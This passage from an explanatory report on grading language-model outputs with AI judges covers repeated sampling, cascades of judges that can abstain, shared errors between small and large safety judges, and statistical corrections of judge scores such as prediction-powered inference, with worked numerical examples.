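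The benefit of repeated sampling is probably smaller in other kinds of grading, because much of it came from breaking ties. A verifier that only labels responses "correct" or "incorrect" has no such ties to break. With one sample, GPT-5.4 had a tie for the top score on 20.4% of questions, all of which counted as errors. With eight samples, it had ties on 4.5%. In the extreme case where every tie was between the best response and one other, awarding half a point for a tie would have raised the single-sample score to 81.9% and the eight-sample score to 83.7%, leaving a gain of less than two points.

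Repeated sampling also costs less with OpenAI's API, which can return several outputs for one input and charges for the input only once. Eight samples therefore cost five times as much as one, instead of eight times. The saving would be even larger for a verifier that reads a long response and writes one token. There would be no saving with a provider that charges for the input every time.

### Cascades that can decline to judge

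In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had much more success with a cascade of judges that predicted which of two responses people would prefer. Mistral 7B, a small open model, judged first. When a model was unsure, the system passed the comparison to the next one, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the system gave no verdict.

To measure a judge's confidence, the researchers showed it a few preferences from one human annotator, asked for its own choice, and repeated this with examples from other annotators. If the choices varied, confidence was low. They then used about 500 human-labelled pairs to set a confidence threshold for each judge, starting at the strictest and lowering it step by step while a statistical upper limit on the rate of disagreement with people stayed below a chosen value. This guarantees the desired level of agreement with 90% probability,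 provided that new pairs resemble the labelled ones.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs. A cascade with a target of 80% agreement judged 77.6% of pairs and agreed with people on 80.2% of those, at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost. A cascade without GPT-4 reached the same agreement at 12.6% of the cost, but judged only 68.3% of pairs. These costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, so running the open models would add to them.

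A stricter target made the cascade much less economical. With a target of 85% agreement and five sets of examples per judge, it gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of those verdicts, covering 11% of all pairs. The system also called GPT-4 on the 37% of pairs that ended without a verdict, bringing its share to nearly half. The total cost was 2.8 times that of asking GPT-4 once about every pair.

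The two studies are compatible. Jung and colleagues raised agreement mostly by leaving out hard cases, on which people also disagreed more, while Lail and Markham required a verdict on every question. Jung and colleagues also used judges that differed more in price, and they set their thresholds using human labels. Repetition added little in their study. Asking GPT-4 with five sets of examples instead of one raised its agreement with people from 77.8% to only 78.5%, in a task where ties were not the problem.

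A judge that can decline difficult cases suits a company that can send those cases to people. It is less suitable for a benchmark, because if the graded model does worse on the skipped cases, its score on the rest will overstate its overall performance.

### Mistakes that never reach the larger judge

A cascade cannot correct a confident mistake by its first judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a safety-grading cascade in which a small judge estimates the probability that a response is harmful and sends uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini. Among 200 human-labelled responses, the small judge confidently passed ten harmful ones. When the researchers showed those ten to GPT-4o-mini, it flagged none as harmful. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, and it was the same one.

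A better second judge did help with the uncertain cases. GPT-5.6-Sol caught eight of the nine harmful responses in that group and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. The human labels are open to dispute, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 responses. But the ten misses suggest that judges of very different sizes can make the same mistakes, in which case sending more cases to the larger judge would not help.

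The choice of when to call a second judge matters even when the first is a simple program. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a pipeline that graded by string matching and used their classifier only when the program could not find a final answer in the response.

| Task | String matching | With classifier as fallback | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
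| Context extraction | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The fallback recovered only 14% to 39% of the accuracy that the classifier could have added, because answers that the program found but wrongly rejected never reached the classifier. If the program fails to find an answer in 20% of responses, the fallback uses about a fifth as much computation as the classifier alone, which already uses very little.

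It is better to call the second judge only when the program rejects an answer, as hybrid verifiers for reinforcement learning do, because Math-Verify's acceptances rarely need a second check. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the program recognises 90% of those correct answers, the program settles 54% of cases with almost no compute and passes the other 46% to the second judge.

### Correcting a score with hand-labelled responses

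An evaluator can also keep a cheap judge and correct its scores afterwards, which matters because even an accurate judge can rank models wrongly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right on a share r of responses can score a model too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. It can therefore rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is six percentage points for a judge that is right 97% of the time.

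The correction reverses the formula for the reported score:

true score = (reported score − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR)

Suppose a small judge accepts 58% of a model's 10,000 responses. People label another 500 responses from the same model and find 320 correct and 180 wrong. The judge rejected 40 of the correct ones, an FNR of 12.5%, and accepted 9 of the wrong ones, an FPR of 5%. The corrected score is

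(0.58 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.125) = 0.53/0.825 = 64.2%

The reported score was therefore about six points too low.

The correction is only as precise as the estimates of the judge's error rates. In this example, the standard error of the corrected score is 1.7 points, and most of it comes from uncertainty about the false negative rate. The 500 human labels alone would give a score of 64.0% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improved precision only about as much as 290 more human labels would have.

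Prediction-powered inference, which Dorner and colleagues describe, makes better use of the same data. It subtracts the judge's score from the human score on the labelled sample, then adds the difference to the judge's score on the other responses. Here people accepted 64.0% of the sample and the judge accepted 57.8%, a difference of 6.2 points. The judge accepted 58.0% of the other responses, so the corrected score is 64.2%. This is the same estimate as before, but its standard error is 1.5 points. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, and with the best weight it is never less precise than the human labels alone.

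Either method can fail if the labelled sample comes from a different model from the one being graded. The denominator of the correction formula is Youden's J, which in Fiedler's biology test was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for another. Using the first value for the second model would make the corrected score badly wrong. Even with the right value, dividing by 0.18 turns a one-point error in the reported score into an error of more than five points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can account for different error rates on different kinds of output.

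The sample also has to be fairly large. Measuring a false negative rate of 10% with a standard error of one point takes 900 responses that people have labelled correct. In fields such as medicine, where only experts can label the responses, the labelling can cost more than all the machine grading. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues study how few human labels are enough to assess a judge.

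### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on what such corrections can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, even an unlimited number of free verdicts can make each human label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.64, so 500 labels could do the work of up to 1,400. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many responses it grades.

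Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The most informative judge with that accuracy would reject all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and another 10% that are correct, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels without the judge.

The limit applies to evaluations of the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In the paper's experiments on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, savings rarely exceeded half, and did so only when strong judges graded much weaker models.

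A reference answer can lift a small judge above the limit, because the judge no longer has to know as much as the model it grades. If a verifier is right on 97% of responses from a model that scores 80%, each human label can be worth between five and six labels used without the verifier. If the same verifier grades a model that scores 98%, it makes more mistakes than the model does, and each label is again worth at most two.
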